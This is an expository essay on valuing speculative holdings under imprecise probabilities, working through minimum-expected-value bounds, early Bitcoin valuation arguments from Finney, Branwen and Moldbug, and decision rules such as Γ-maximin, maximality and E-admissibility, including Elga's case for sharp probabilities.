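Suppose the lottery publishes only a range of odds for the $2 ticket, from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 400,000, and keeps the exact odds, still one in a million, in a sealed envelope. Buyers can no longer calculate the ticket's exact expected value, but they still receive $1 on average for every $2 they spend.

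The buyer doesn't know this, and could reasonably think the ticket worth anything from 25 cents to $2.50. Knight wrote about a similar case, in which a man knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each. Knight thought that if the man had to bet, he would have to act as if the chances were equal. This advice is harder to apply to the sealed ticket. If the buyer treats every probability in the range as equally likely, the ticket is worth about $1.38. If she instead treats the odds as equally likely to be 1 in any whole number from 400,000 to 4 million, it is worth about 64 cents. She should refuse to pay $2 on either calculation, but at a price of $1 she should buy on the first and refuse on the second.

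Knight also held that in a single, isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether someone can measure the uncertainty. A buyer whose best estimate of the odds is one in a million would then treat the sealed ticket like the ordinary one, and refuse both at $2. But Ellsberg found that most people would pay much less to bet on an urn of unknown make-up than on one with equal numbers of red and black balls, even after seeing a small, evenly divided sample from the unknown urn. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Unless the buyer shares their preference, none of this gives her a reason to prefer the sealed ticket.

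The envelope may even be a reason for suspicion. The operator of a lottery with unusually good odds would normally advertise them, so a buyer might guess that sealed odds are near the bad end of the range. This objection applies more to shares in a company whose founder knows things that the buyers don't than to the valve, whose inventor may be as ignorant of the odds as everyone else.

Knight's theory of profit offers a better argument for seeking out holdings whose expected value nobody can calculate. In his theory, profit comes from uncertainty that businesses can't measure, because competition turns measurable risks into ordinary costs. Similarly, Cash WinFall's favourable lottery tickets attracted syndicates that could calculate their expected value. If most people dislike unknown odds, they may also leave some good holdings underpriced.

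But unmeasurable uncertainty produces losses as well as profits, and Knight's argument doesn't show that the buyers of such holdings gain on average. His argument also makes the low price the reason to buy. At 20 cents, the sealed ticket would be a good purchase because even its minimum expected value is 25 cents, but the ordinary ticket would be a good purchase at that price too.

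## How is a minimum expected value worked out when the odds are unknown?

The valve has a minimum expected value because people who know the trade put its chance of success at 0.5% or more. Nobody had comparable experience with Bitcoin when it appeared in 2009, yet several early supporters argued from very rough figures that a coin was worth more than it cost. Their arguments use simple arithmetic with only one probability and one payoff.

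### The one-scenario bound

Pick one scenario in which the holding succeeds. Let p be the lowest chance of that scenario that the evidence leaves open, and v the least that the holding would pay if it happened. If no outcome pays less than zero, then

expected value ≥ p × v

To see why, split the expected value into two parts:

(chance of the scenario × average payoff in it) + (chance of anything else × average payoff then)

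The second part can't be negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total. In the first part, the chance is at least p and the average payoff is at least v, so their product is at least p × v.

For the valve, 0.5% of $200 is $1, which is exactly the minimum because the stake pays nothing if no manufacturer wants the valve. If a holding might also pay in other scenarios, its true minimum can be higher than the bound. To calculate this bound, the buyer doesn't need to know the exact odds, the best possible outcome or what happens in the other scenarios.

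The same inequality, called Markov's inequality, also limits how likely a large payoff can be. If a holding can't pay less than zero and its expected payoff is $2, the chance that it pays $200 or more is at most 1%.

Combining two weak judgements about the odds can sometimes give a minimum expected value above the price, even when neither does so alone. Suppose another invention costs $2 and could pay various amounts. The evidence supports at least a 3% chance that it pays $50 or more, which gives a minimum of $1.50. It also supports at least a 0.5% chance that it pays $200 or more, which gives a minimum of $1. To combine them, the buyer can count $50 at 3% and only the further $150 at 0.5%, because the first $50 of the larger payoff is already counted. This gives a minimum of $2.25, which is more than the price.

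Possible losses weaken the bound. Losing the stake doesn't matter here, because expected value is measured before subtracting the price, but some holdings can cost their owners more than they paid. If the owner can lose at most L when the scenario does not happen, then

expected value ≥ p × v − (1 − p) × L

Suppose the valve's owner had to pay $1 towards cleaning up the workshop if the valve failed. The minimum would fall from $1 to half a cent, because at the lowest credible chance of success the owner would pay that dollar 199 times out of 200. When success is unlikely, a small cost of failure can cancel out a large prize. If the possible loss has no limit, as for someone who has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later, the formula gives no minimum.

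Delay also lowers the minimum. At the discount factor of 0.96 a year used earlier for Bitcoin, $200 that arrives in ten years is worth about $133 today, so the valve's minimum would be 66 cents.

### Hal Finney's bet of a few cents

*Bitcoin v0.1 released* (Nakamoto, 2009) announced the first version of the Bitcoin software to a cryptography mailing list. The programmer Hal Finney replied on January 10, 2009, that it was hard to find a reasonable argument for any particular value above zero for bitcoin, and offered what he called "an amusing thought experiment".

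Finney imagined that Bitcoin became the world's dominant payment system. He assumed that the coins would then be worth as much as all the world's household wealth, which he had seen estimated at $100 trillion to $300 trillion. Divided among 20 million coins, that is $5 million to $15 million each, and he used $10 million. People could produce a coin at the time with a few cents' worth of computing, so he put the payoff at "something like 100 million to 1", which implies a cost of 10 cents per coin. He then asked whether the odds against such a success were really that long.

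Finney worked out a break-even probability and left his readers to decide whether the true chance was higher. He never said how low the chance could be, so his calculation doesn't quite give a minimum expected value. A cautious reader would use the lowest payoff in his range, $5 million, which gives a break-even probability of 1 in 50 million for a coin that cost 10 cents. If that reader thought the chance was at least one in a million, the minimum expected value would be $5.

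The payoff estimate is the weakest step. People keep most of their wealth in houses, land and businesses, and a payment system can be dominant without being worth as much as all of these together. If the coins replaced only a money supply of $22 trillion, the figure that Isch-Taudien and Monnet use for the United States, each would be worth about $1.1 million, and the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 11 million. The argument can hold even if the payoff is overestimated by much more than this. With a payoff of $5,000, a thousandth of Finney's lowest figure, a 10-cent coin would break even at a probability of 1 in 50,000.

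The replies to Finney's message were about the probability. Jonathan Thornburg, an astronomer at Indiana University, thought no major government was likely to allow Bitcoin to operate on a large scale in its existing form. Finney called this "certainly a valid point" but answered that Bitcoin had no company for a government to shut down, and that file-sharing networks had survived even though governments disliked them.

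Thornburg's objection would have to be almost certainly right to defeat the bet. Suppose a reader was 99.99% sure that governments would stop Bitcoin, and gave it only a 1% chance of dominance if they didn't. The overall chance would be one in a million, still 50 times the break-even probability. But few people can tell whether their confidence ought to be 99.99% or 99.9999%, and the second figure would reduce the chance to 1 in 100 million, below break-even. (Whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities of vast payoffs is partly a question of how much to stake.)

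Nakamoto gave a different reason to get some coins "in case it catches on". If enough people thought the same way, the expectation would become "a self fulfilling prophecy". This makes p harder to judge, because p then depends partly on how many other people find the argument convincing. Supporters of any later coin could also make the same argument.

### From 0.05% to $25 a coin

In February 2011, when a bitcoin cost 91 cents, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, discussed Bitcoin in a thread called "Making money with Bitcoin?". One of them, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, forecast that a coin could someday be worth "upwards of $10,000", as Scott Alexander recalled in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018).

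Branwen's scenario was more modest than Finney's. He put the chance of Bitcoin eventually replacing "a decent size fiat currency" (ordinary government money) at between 0 and 0.1%. He divided the money in such a currency by 21 million coins, which gave at least $10,000 per coin, and halved that to $5,000. Using the middle of his probability range, 0.05%, he concluded that a coin was worth $25 to him.

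The correct product is $2.50. Branwen wrote 0.05% as 0.005 instead of 0.0005, which made the coin look ten times as valuable. The corrected value is still about 2.7 times the coin's price.

The $5,000 in his calculation is a cautious figure, half the least he expected a coin to be worth if the scenario happened, so it could serve as v in the bound. But the 0.05% is the midpoint of his stated range of chances, which starts at zero, so the minimum expected value is also zero.

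| Chance of success | Expected value at $5,000 a coin | Expected value at $10,000 a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | $0 | $0 |
| 0.05% (midpoint) | $2.50 | $5 |
| 0.1% (highest) | $5 | $10 |

At $5,000 a coin, the break-even probability was 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,500. A little over four fifths of Branwen's range lies above that, so a buyer could reasonably have thought the coin a good purchase, but the range didn't guarantee it. For the minimum expected value to exceed the 91-cent price, he would have needed a reason to rule out every probability below 1 in 5,500. He probably wrote "0" without meaning that success was impossible. The midpoint would hardly change if the range started at 0.001% instead, but a lower bound of 0 makes the minimum expected value zero.

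Branwen considered mining coins, which means running a computer that does calculations for the network and receives new coins in return. He cautiously guessed that he would mine 74 coins in a year and spend three hours on it, which he valued at $30 in total. To test how much his conclusion depended on his assumptions, he reduced the payoff to $500 a coin and found that mining would lose money only if the chance of success was below about 0.08%. That figure is right, since 74 × $500 is $37,000 and $30 is about 0.08% of it. Branwen took this as a sign that his conclusion was robust, but his own estimate of the chance of success was 0.05%, which is below that threshold.

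| Payoff per coin | Break-even probability | Expected value of 74 coins at 0.05% | After subtracting $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.008% | $185 | $155 gain |
| $500 | 0.08% | $18.50 | $11.50 loss |

With the right probability, the plan fails the check at $500 and needs a payoff of about $811 a coin to break even. With the mistaken 0.5%, it would have passed easily. Branwen mentions only a halved payoff when summarizing the check, so the $500 may have been a mistake for $5,000, and the plan does pass at that price. Neither version includes the cost of electricity.

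Mining also had a simpler justification, which didn't depend on the coins' chance of ever replacing a currency. At the price at the time, 74 coins would have sold for about $67, more than twice the value of Branwen's time.

### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, who had proposed a similar currency, b-money, in 1998, wrote a reply that is preserved in *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining*, a page in an online Bitcoin archive. His main point was that anyone who really valued a coin at $25 should simply pay cash for some, and he added that the price was below $2. He suggested that most people either had not considered that a coin might be worth more than $10,000 or thought the chance was closer to 0.01%. At that chance, a $10,000 payoff has an expected value of $1, about the market price.

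Branwen agreed that he should buy, but said he had very little money and wasn't confident enough in his analysis to commit anything except electricity and time. Another member replied that Branwen didn't really value a coin at $25, then. Ramsey, who measured beliefs by the bets people accept, would have sympathised with this reply. Lack of money is a fair reason not to spend hundreds of dollars, but a weaker reason not to buy a single coin at less than a tenth of its supposed value. Branwen seems to have treated his 0.05% as a guess that he would not yet bet on.

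Branwen also suggested that others held back because educated and technical people generally refuse to act on reasoning that resembles lotteries or Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The resemblance probably did put people off, but it does not show that the arithmetic is wrong.

Dai raised a more useful doubt about p. He had not analysed the security of Bitcoin's design and thought few other cryptographers had. In his experience, such designs often contained flaws that nobody found until experts looked. The lowest credible chance of success has to allow for every way of failing, including hidden technical faults, not just a lack of users. Dai still bought a graphics card and started mining, and he later described turning about $300 into a six-figure sum.

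### A million to one

Branwen also quoted the blogger Mencius Moldbug (the pen name of Curtis Yarvin), whose version does give a minimum. Moldbug supposed that Bitcoin became the global monetary system and that the world's money was worth $100 trillion, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. Each of the 21 million coins would then be worth about $4.76 million. He wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of this made it worth buying a few coins at 90 cents each, and he thought the real chance was higher.

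The arithmetic is correct, since a one-in-a-million chance of $4.76 million has an expected value of $4.76, more than five times the price. The conclusion would hold even if the $100 trillion figure were much too high. If the world's money were worth about $19 trillion, the coins would still break even at the same odds.

| Argument | Payoff per coin | Lowest chance stated | Minimum expected value | Cost per coin | Break-even probability |
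|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finney, 2009 | $5 million (his lowest) | None | Not stated | 10 cents | 1 in 50 million |
| Branwen, 2011 | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | 91 cents | 1 in 5,500 |
| Moldbug, 2011 | $4.76 million | 1 in a million | $4.76 | 90 cents | 1 in 5.3 million |

The difficulty is that Moldbug didn't derive the one-in-a-million chance from anything. He used it as an example of a chance so small that nobody would think Bitcoin's prospects were worse. But one in ten million also sounds very small, and it would have cut the minimum to 48 cents, about half the price. Most people have no feeling for the difference between these two chances, and nothing known about Bitcoin in 2011 clearly supported one over the other.

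A minimum expected value is therefore only as good as the reason for its lowest probability. "Surely it can't be less likely than that" may be a sincere judgement, but it isn't evidence. (Even a well-supported minimum may not be enough to choose by, which is a separate problem.)

### Adding up the minimum probabilities

One way to test such a judgement is to apply it to every similar holding. Coingecko's *Bitcoin Price* page listed 21,071 coins in early December 2026. Suppose there are 20,000 and at most one of them can become the world's dominant money. Someone who says that each has a chance of at least 0.01% is committed to a total of

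20,000 × 0.01% = 200%

which is impossible, because the chances of outcomes that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100%.

The mistake would also cost money. A person who pays 1 cent for a promise of $100 if a particular token wins is treating that token's chance of winning as 0.01%. Buying such a promise for each of the 20,000 tokens costs $200, and the buyer can collect $100 at most.

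So the minimum chances of 20,000 rival tokens can't average more than 1 in 20,000. The limit is usually much lower, because no token may ever win. If the evidence leaves open that the chance that some token wins is only 1%, the minimum chances can't add up to more than 1%, or average more than 1 in 2 million. A token with that average minimum chance would have a minimum expected value of $2.38 at Moldbug's payoff, and a quarter of a cent at Branwen's $5,000.

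The limit applies to inventions too. If several hundred valve designs were competing for one contract, at most 200 of them could each have a minimum chance of 0.5%, and the number could reach 200 only if one of the designs was certain to win.

This check doesn't show that any particular minimum is too high. A buyer can consistently give Bitcoin at least a 1% chance if the minimums for the other tokens are low enough. But the buyer then needs a reason to favour Bitcoin over the others, such as its being the oldest or the most widely held. Coingecko put it at 49.5% of the value of all cryptocurrencies. In January 2009 Finney had no rival tokens to count, although a careful buyer might have counted earlier, failed attempts at electronic money.

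A member of the LessWrong thread asked whether several electronic currencies could exist side by side. If they could, the tokens' chances of success might add up to more than 100%, but the successful tokens would have to share the prize, as the holders of matching lottery tickets do. Together, the tokens can't be worth more than all the world's money, so their expected values can't add up to more than that either. If each of 20,000 tokens had a minimum expected value of 0.01% of the world's money, their total would be at least twice as much money as there is.

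A minimum probability can pass this check and still be implausible. Moldbug's one in a million passes, because 20,000 such chances add up to only 2%. But it makes every token's total supply worth at least $100 million, a millionth of $100 trillion. Apart from Bitcoin and Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, the tokens on Coingecko's list were worth about $36 million each on average. Anyone who accepts this minimum would have to regard most of them, and any newly created token, as great bargains.

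### What Bitcoin's rise shows about the odds

Bitcoin's price has swung sharply in both directions. Hostetler (2026), in *Current price of Bitcoin for Oct. 7, 2026*, reported a price of $83,759, down from $121,387 a year earlier. Hostetler's report for December 2, 2026 gave a price of $59,818.

Bitcoin's price then fell much faster, after the US National Security Agency and technology companies warned that advances in artificial intelligence and quantum computing threatened existing encryption. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) put the price at $50,330 on December 4. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported a further fall early the next day, although US agencies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". By that evening the price was back to about $44,100, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin's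 Dec. 6 Market Reading Shows $44,007.30 Quote and 4.12% Gain* (2026).

Even at that price, a coin was worth about 48,000 times the 91 cents it had cost in February 2011. That gain does not by itself show that the early supporters had the probability right.

However, the event they were estimating has not happened. Bitcoin has not replaced a decent-sized national currency, let alone become the world's money. Alexander noted in 2018 that it had passed $10,000, for unclear reasons, without doing what Branwen thought this would require. The gain came from outcomes that the one-scenario bound leaves out. This is why the expected value can be well above the bound, but the gain is not evidence that the scenario itself had a 0.05% chance, or even a one-in-a-million chance.

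Even if the scenario had happened, one success would be only weak evidence of how likely it had been. A success is ten times as probable at a chance of 0.1% as at 0.01%, and it would refute anyone who had meant the zero literally. But that comparison is fair only if the observer picked Bitcoin before knowing the result, and most people now discuss the 2011 thread because Bitcoin went up. Among 20,000 unrelated long shots, each with a 0.01% chance, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, so someone looking back for a winner will usually find one.

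Alexander viewed the early arguments more favourably. He thought that Bitcoin had been undervalued "under a broad range of assumptions", and that arguments from an extreme upside sometimes work. Moldbug had recommended buying no more than ten coins. Ten coins would have cost about $10 and were worth $116,000 when Alexander wrote, so a chance of about 1 in 11,600 of reaching that value would have been enough for the purchase to break even on average. Alexander added that people who accept such arguments need only one of them to be right.

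He is right about the range of assumptions, because most of Branwen's range was above the break-even probability. His last point depends on how many such arguments there are. A person who put $10 into every scheme that looked as promising as Bitcoin did in 2011 would gain overall only if more than about 1 in 11,600 of them did as well as Bitcoin. Bitcoin's success alone can't establish that rate, because nobody in 2011 could have followed a rule that accepted this argument and rejected all the others like it. The evidence would have to come from what buyers of many long shots have earned.

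December's fall in Bitcoin's price doesn't prove the doubters right. Dai's warning about undiscovered flaws looks more relevant than it did at the peak, but nobody has publicly shown that Bitcoin's encryption is broken. We also can't tell from the price whose arithmetic was correct, because someone who bought a coin in 2011 based on the mistaken figure of $25 made as much money as someone who had worked out the correct figure of $2.50.

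## When does a minimum expected value settle the choice?

Moldbug's minimum of $4.76 for a 90-cent coin would have settled the choice for anyone who accepted his one-in-a-million chance, because any higher chance makes the coin worth more. A minimum below the price is harder to use. Wildeford (2013) described such a bet in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, an essay on charitable giving. A lottery ticket costs $2 and could win $100, and the player knows only that the chance of winning is between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10.

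Suppose a ticket costs $2, pays $100 if it wins, and has a chance of winning somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. Its minimum expected value is $100/150, or 67 cents, and its maximum is $10. The player breaks even if the chance is 1 in 50, which is inside the range, so the player can calculate the minimum and still not know whether to play.

Wildeford found the bet unappealing and compared it to donating to speculative causes, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. He preferred charities with clear near-term benefits, except when a donation would teach him something about a cause's impact. He acknowledged that the stated odds might be slightly wrong, but a small error would hardly matter, since the lowest chance would have to triple for the bet to break even.

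In the comments on *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, one reader thought stock in a start-up with an unfamiliar product was a better comparison. Another replied that players should expect to lose because the lottery sets the rules, so the true odds would be near the bottom of the range.

A player with no such clue might replace the range with a best guess. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the bet is worth $5.33. If the odds are equally likely to be 1 in any whole number from 10 to 150, it is worth $1.96. As with the sealed lottery ticket, two reasonable ways of averaging lead to opposite decisions.

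### Four rules for choosing with a range

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that use the range itself. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them, including these four:

- **Interval dominance:** reject an option if the minimum expected value of some alternative is above the option's maximum.
- **Highest minimum:** choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this rule in 1989, and it is often called Γ-maximin.
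- **Maximality:** reject an option if a single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The statistician Peter Walley developed this rule in a 1991 book.
- **E-admissibility:** keep an option only if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, at one or more of the probabilities in the range. The philosopher Isaac Levi is its best-known defender.

Suppose the player can either take Wildeford's bet or keep the $2. The $2 lies within the bet's range of 67 cents to $10, so interval dominance rejects neither option. Taking the bet is worth between $1.33 less and $8 more than keeping the money, depending on the true chance. Neither choice is better throughout the range, so maximality also allows both. E-admissibility allows both too, because the bet is better when the chance is above 1 in 50 and keeping the money is better when it is below. Only the highest-minimum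 rule settles the choice, in favor of keeping the $2.

Now suppose the player must spend the $2 on either the bet or a lottery ticket with published odds and an expected value of exactly 90 cents.

| Rule | Bet or keep the $2 | Bet or ticket worth $0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Either | Either |
| Highest minimum | Keep the $2 | Ticket |
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |

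The highest-minimum rule now selects a ticket that loses $1.10 on average. The ticket is better than the bet only if the bet's chance of winning is below 1 in 111, which is true for just 2.5% of the width of the range. (If the player could also keep the $2, all four rules would reject the ticket, because $2 is more than 90 cents.)

The highest-minimum rule ignores any expected value above the minimum. If the best possible odds were 9 in 10 instead of 1 in 10, the bet could be worth $90, but a player following the rule would still choose the 90-cent ticket. If the player knew nothing about the odds, the minimum would be zero, so the player would have to reject every long shot at any price.

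The rule's caution can still be useful. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends the rule for a regulator or health insurer that needs a conclusion to hold for every probability the evidence allows. He calls the result a "guaranteed-value analysis" and doesn't treat it as the only correct way to choose. The rule also fits most people's preference for the bets with known chances in Ellsberg's urn problem.

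Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. Troffaes uses six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70% to show how the rules differ. The table treats his units as dollars.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Minimum | Maximum | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $0 | $1.12 | $2.80 | All except highest minimum |
| 2 | $0 | $4 | $1.20 | $2.88 | All except highest minimum |
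| 3 | $3 | $2 | $2.28 | $2.70 | All except highest minimum |
| 4 | $0.50 | $3 | $1.25 | $2.30 | None |
| 5 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 | All except E-admissibility |
| 6 | $4.10 | −$0.30 | $0.93 | $2.78 | Interval dominance only |

Bet 5 has the highest minimum, but it is never the best choice. Bet 2 is worth more whenever the chance of heads is below about 41%, and bet 3 is worth more whenever it is above 35%. A person could also choose at random between bets 2 and 3, with a 20% chance of taking bet 2. That would pay $2.40 on average whichever way the coin landed, which is 5 cents more than bet 5.

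### The minimum as a buying price

Walley interpreted the minimum in terms of what a person is willing to pay. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda explains that the person is committed to buying at any price below the minimum and selling at any price above the maximum. The theory doesn't specify what the person would do at exactly either limit.

Someone who accepts Wildeford's range is therefore committed to buying the bet at any price below 67 cents and selling it at any price above $10. At $2, they are not committed to either. Under the highest-minimum rule, by contrast, the 67-cent minimum is a reason to refuse to buy at $2.

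De Finetti assumed that a person who won't buy a bet at some price should be happy to sell it at that price, which gives each bet a single fair price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on the idea that a person's buying and selling prices can differ.

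*A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities* (Coolen, 1994) mentions that Walley measured payoffs in lottery tickets to keep attitudes to money out of these prices. A second million dollars may be worth less to someone than the first, but two tickets for the same prize give twice the chance of one.

A person's buying prices also have to be consistent with each other. Miranda imagines a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Paying €5,000 for the first prize or €5,500 for the second might look reasonable by itself, but if Jack does both, he spends €10,500 and can't win more than €10,000. Giving each of 20,000 rival tokens a 0.01% chance of becoming the world's money is the same kind of mistake, because the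 chances add up to 200%.

A player can be unable to choose between the bet and $2 without thinking that they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that a small improvement breaks a tie but often leaves a person undecided between options that are hard to compare. If the player thought the bet was worth exactly $2, cutting the price to $1.99 would make it attractive. With Wildeford's range, $1.99 is as hard to judge as $2, and the price has to fall below 67 cents before the evidence clearly favours buying.

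### When the ranges overlap

Suppose bet A pays $100 and bet B pays $90 if the same event happens, and the event has a chance between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. Bet A is worth between 67 cents and $10, and bet B between 60 cents and $9. The ranges overlap almost completely, but at the same price nobody should choose B, because A is worth more at every probability above zero. Troffaes removes options like B before he applies the rules, because they never pay more than an alternative and sometimes pay less.

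The comparison is less obvious if A costs $2.05 and B costs $2, because B's owner is then 5 cents better off if the event doesn't happen. The average advantage of A is $10 times the chance of the event, minus 5 cents. Even at 1 in 150 this is 1.7 cents, so A is still better throughout the range. Maximality rules out B because it compares the two bets at one probability at a time. Interval dominance doesn't rule out B because it compares A at its worst probability with B at its best, and the event can't have both probabilities at once.

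Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, shows that separate probability ranges can leave out information that a buyer needs. In one example, somebody judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the chance of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, and the chance of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2.

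Someone can choose between a bet that pays $6 for a win and one that pays $6 for a draw. The win bet is worth between $2 and $3, and the draw bet between $1.50 and $3. The original judgements imply that the win bet is never worse on average. But someone who knew only the probability ranges for the three results couldn't rule out a 1/3 chance of a win and a 1/2 chance of a draw, which would make the win bet worth $1 less than the draw bet.

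### Elga's case for exact probabilities

All of this assumes that a reasonable person can have a range of probabilities. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person can't. In his example, someone knows she will be offered two bets on the same event, such as rain tomorrow, one right after the other. She cares only about money, will learn nothing new between the offers, and puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80%.

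| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with an exact probability never refuses both, because she takes A if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But under any of the four rules, a person with a range of probabilities may refuse each bet if she considers it by itself. The highest-minimum rule requires her to refuse, since each bet has a minimum expected value below zero.

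The same thing can happen with Wildeford's bet. Suppose the player can buy it for $2 and then receive $3 for promising someone else $100 if the same event happens. Buying might lose $1.33 on average and selling might lose $7, so a cautious player could refuse both offers, even though accepting both would guarantee a $1 profit.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this result, including betting as if the true probability were the midpoint of the range. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If the chance that the next object is toothpaste is between 10% and 80%, the midpoint rule values a bet that pays $100 if it is toothpaste at exactly $45. But evidence too vague to support an exact probability also seems too vague to support an exact price.

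Another suggestion is that refusing bet A should make the person more confident of rain, so that she then accepts B. Elga replies that her choice is not evidence about the weather. She could instead refuse A only if she plans to accept B, but he objects that B has the same consequences for her whether or not she made a plan. He raises a similar objection to judging the two choices as a sequence.

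### Replies to Elga

Chandler pointed out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014) that some rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made the same point in a separate reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga accepted this in an erratum.

The highest-minimum rule can avoid the problem if the person thinks ahead and considers her total winnings. If she has already taken A, adding B raises her minimum from −$5 to a certain $5, so she will take B. If she has refused A, she will refuse B too and end up with nothing. She knows this when she decides about A, so she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and she takes A. To reason this way, she doesn't need an exact probability, a change of opinion or a plan she might later want to break.

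Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a rule can be reasonable even if it permits someone to refuse both bets. They also argue that the rule favoured by Chandler, Sahlin and Weirich gives odd results in other decisions. According to the encyclopedia, even if no rule for ranges worked well, this would be a problem about making decisions, and wouldn't show that people ought to have exact beliefs. People also struggle to make consistent choices between goods that are hard to compare, such as two very different careers.

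I̶t seems to me

 that these replies work best when the person knows about both offers in advance. If the second offer comes as a surprise, she may miss a certain gain, but she had no way of knowing this when she refused the first.

Grilo (2026) accepts Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post about Elga's paper, and uses the argument to dismiss the claim that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

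Even if Elga is right, his conclusion doesn't settle whether anyone should take Wildeford's bet, because he allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different exact probabilities.

### When a minimum is enough to beat a price

A minimum expected value above the price justifies buying instead of keeping the money. This holds under all four rules and for any exact probability inside the range, so the buyer doesn't have to take a side in the dispute over Elga's argument. A maximum below the price justifies refusing. If the price lies between the two, only the highest-minimum rule gives an answer. If the minimum equals the price, buying is never worse on average, but it might be no better.

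For Wildeford's bet, any one of these changes would be enough:

- The price falls below 67 cents.
- The prize rises above $300.
- New evidence raises the lowest chance above 1 in 50.

Raising the highest estimate of the chance of winning would not settle the choice. If it rose from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the bet's expected value could be as high as $50, but the minimum would still be 67 cents.

The result also depends on whose opinions set the range. Coolen describes two ways to combine experts' opinions. A group can use the lowest of its members' minimums, a price that every member would pay, or the highest, a price that at least one would pay. A minimum meant to persuade every expert has to be the lowest one, and using the highest can produce contradictions. In his example, one expert would sell a $1 bet that a machine part fails within two years for anything over 78 cents, and another would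 buy it for anything under 80 cents. A group that followed both would be willing to buy and sell the same bet at 79 cents.

All of these rules compare averages, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out for three of them. A good minimum therefore doesn't make a win likely. If the lowest chance in Wildeford's bet rose to 1 in 40, the minimum would be $2.50 and the bet would be worth taking at $2, but the player would still lose at least nine times out of ten.

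### When a minimum is enough to beat a rival bet

Beating another bet is harder, because the rival may also have a range. After subtracting each bet's price, bet A is better than bet B at every probability the evidence allows if

minimum of (A − B) > 0

where A − B is the difference between their expected values, calculated at the same probabilities. This quantity always lies between two others that are easier to calculate:

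(minimum of A) − (maximum of B) ≤ minimum of (A − B) ≤ (minimum of A) − (minimum of B)

The left-hand side is the test used in interval dominance. If it is above zero, A is certainly better on average, but A can also be better when it is below zero, as with the $100 and $90 bets. The right-hand side compares the two minimums. If it is zero or less, A can't be better throughout the range. If it is above zero, A might be better throughout, but the buyer must check the difference directly.

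The valve stake and Wildeford's bet both cost $2, and the valve has the higher minimum, $1 against 67 cents. But their chances of success are unrelated, so the valve's chance could be at the bottom of its range while the bet's is at the top, which would make the valve worth $9 less than the bet. In the opposite case, it would be worth $5.33 more. The valve's higher minimum therefore settles the choice only for someone who has already adopted the highest-minimum rule.

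A's minimum is enough by itself when B has an exact expected value, because B's minimum and maximum are then the same. A lottery ticket with a known expected value is therefore easy to compare against. Wildeford's bet would be worth more than the ticket's expected 90 cents throughout its range if its lowest chance of winning were above 0.9%. It would still be a doubtful purchase at $2, because an expected value above 90 cents can be well below the price.

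Researchers still use different rules for different purposes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses minimum expected values to choose actions for software that has to perform well in the worst case. Iskandar recommends choosing the rule before seeing the results. This is sensible for buyers of speculative holdings too, because otherwise an enthusiast could quote the maximum and a critic the minimum from the same evidence.

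A lottery ticket's minimum expected value can also exceed its price, as it did for Cash WinFall tickets in a roll-down. A minimum above the price is a good reason to buy something, but it doesn't show that it isn't a lottery ticket.

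## Does it matter when the value becomes known and what the holder can do before then?

Many owners of speculative holdings use time to distinguish them from lottery tickets, because a minimum expected value doesn't separate the two. Unlike a lottery player, who waits for a draw, the owner of a start-up share or a coin receives years of news and may be able to respond to it.

"Timing" can refer to when the uncertainty ends, when the holder can act, or when other people put a price on the asset. These often happen at different times.

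| | Uncertainty ends | Holder can act | Others price it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 lottery ticket | On Saturday | Never | Once, at the sale |
| Valve stake | Gradually, over years | Never, unless a buyer turns up | Rarely |
| The SEC's stock option | By a date in December | Until that date | Every trading day |
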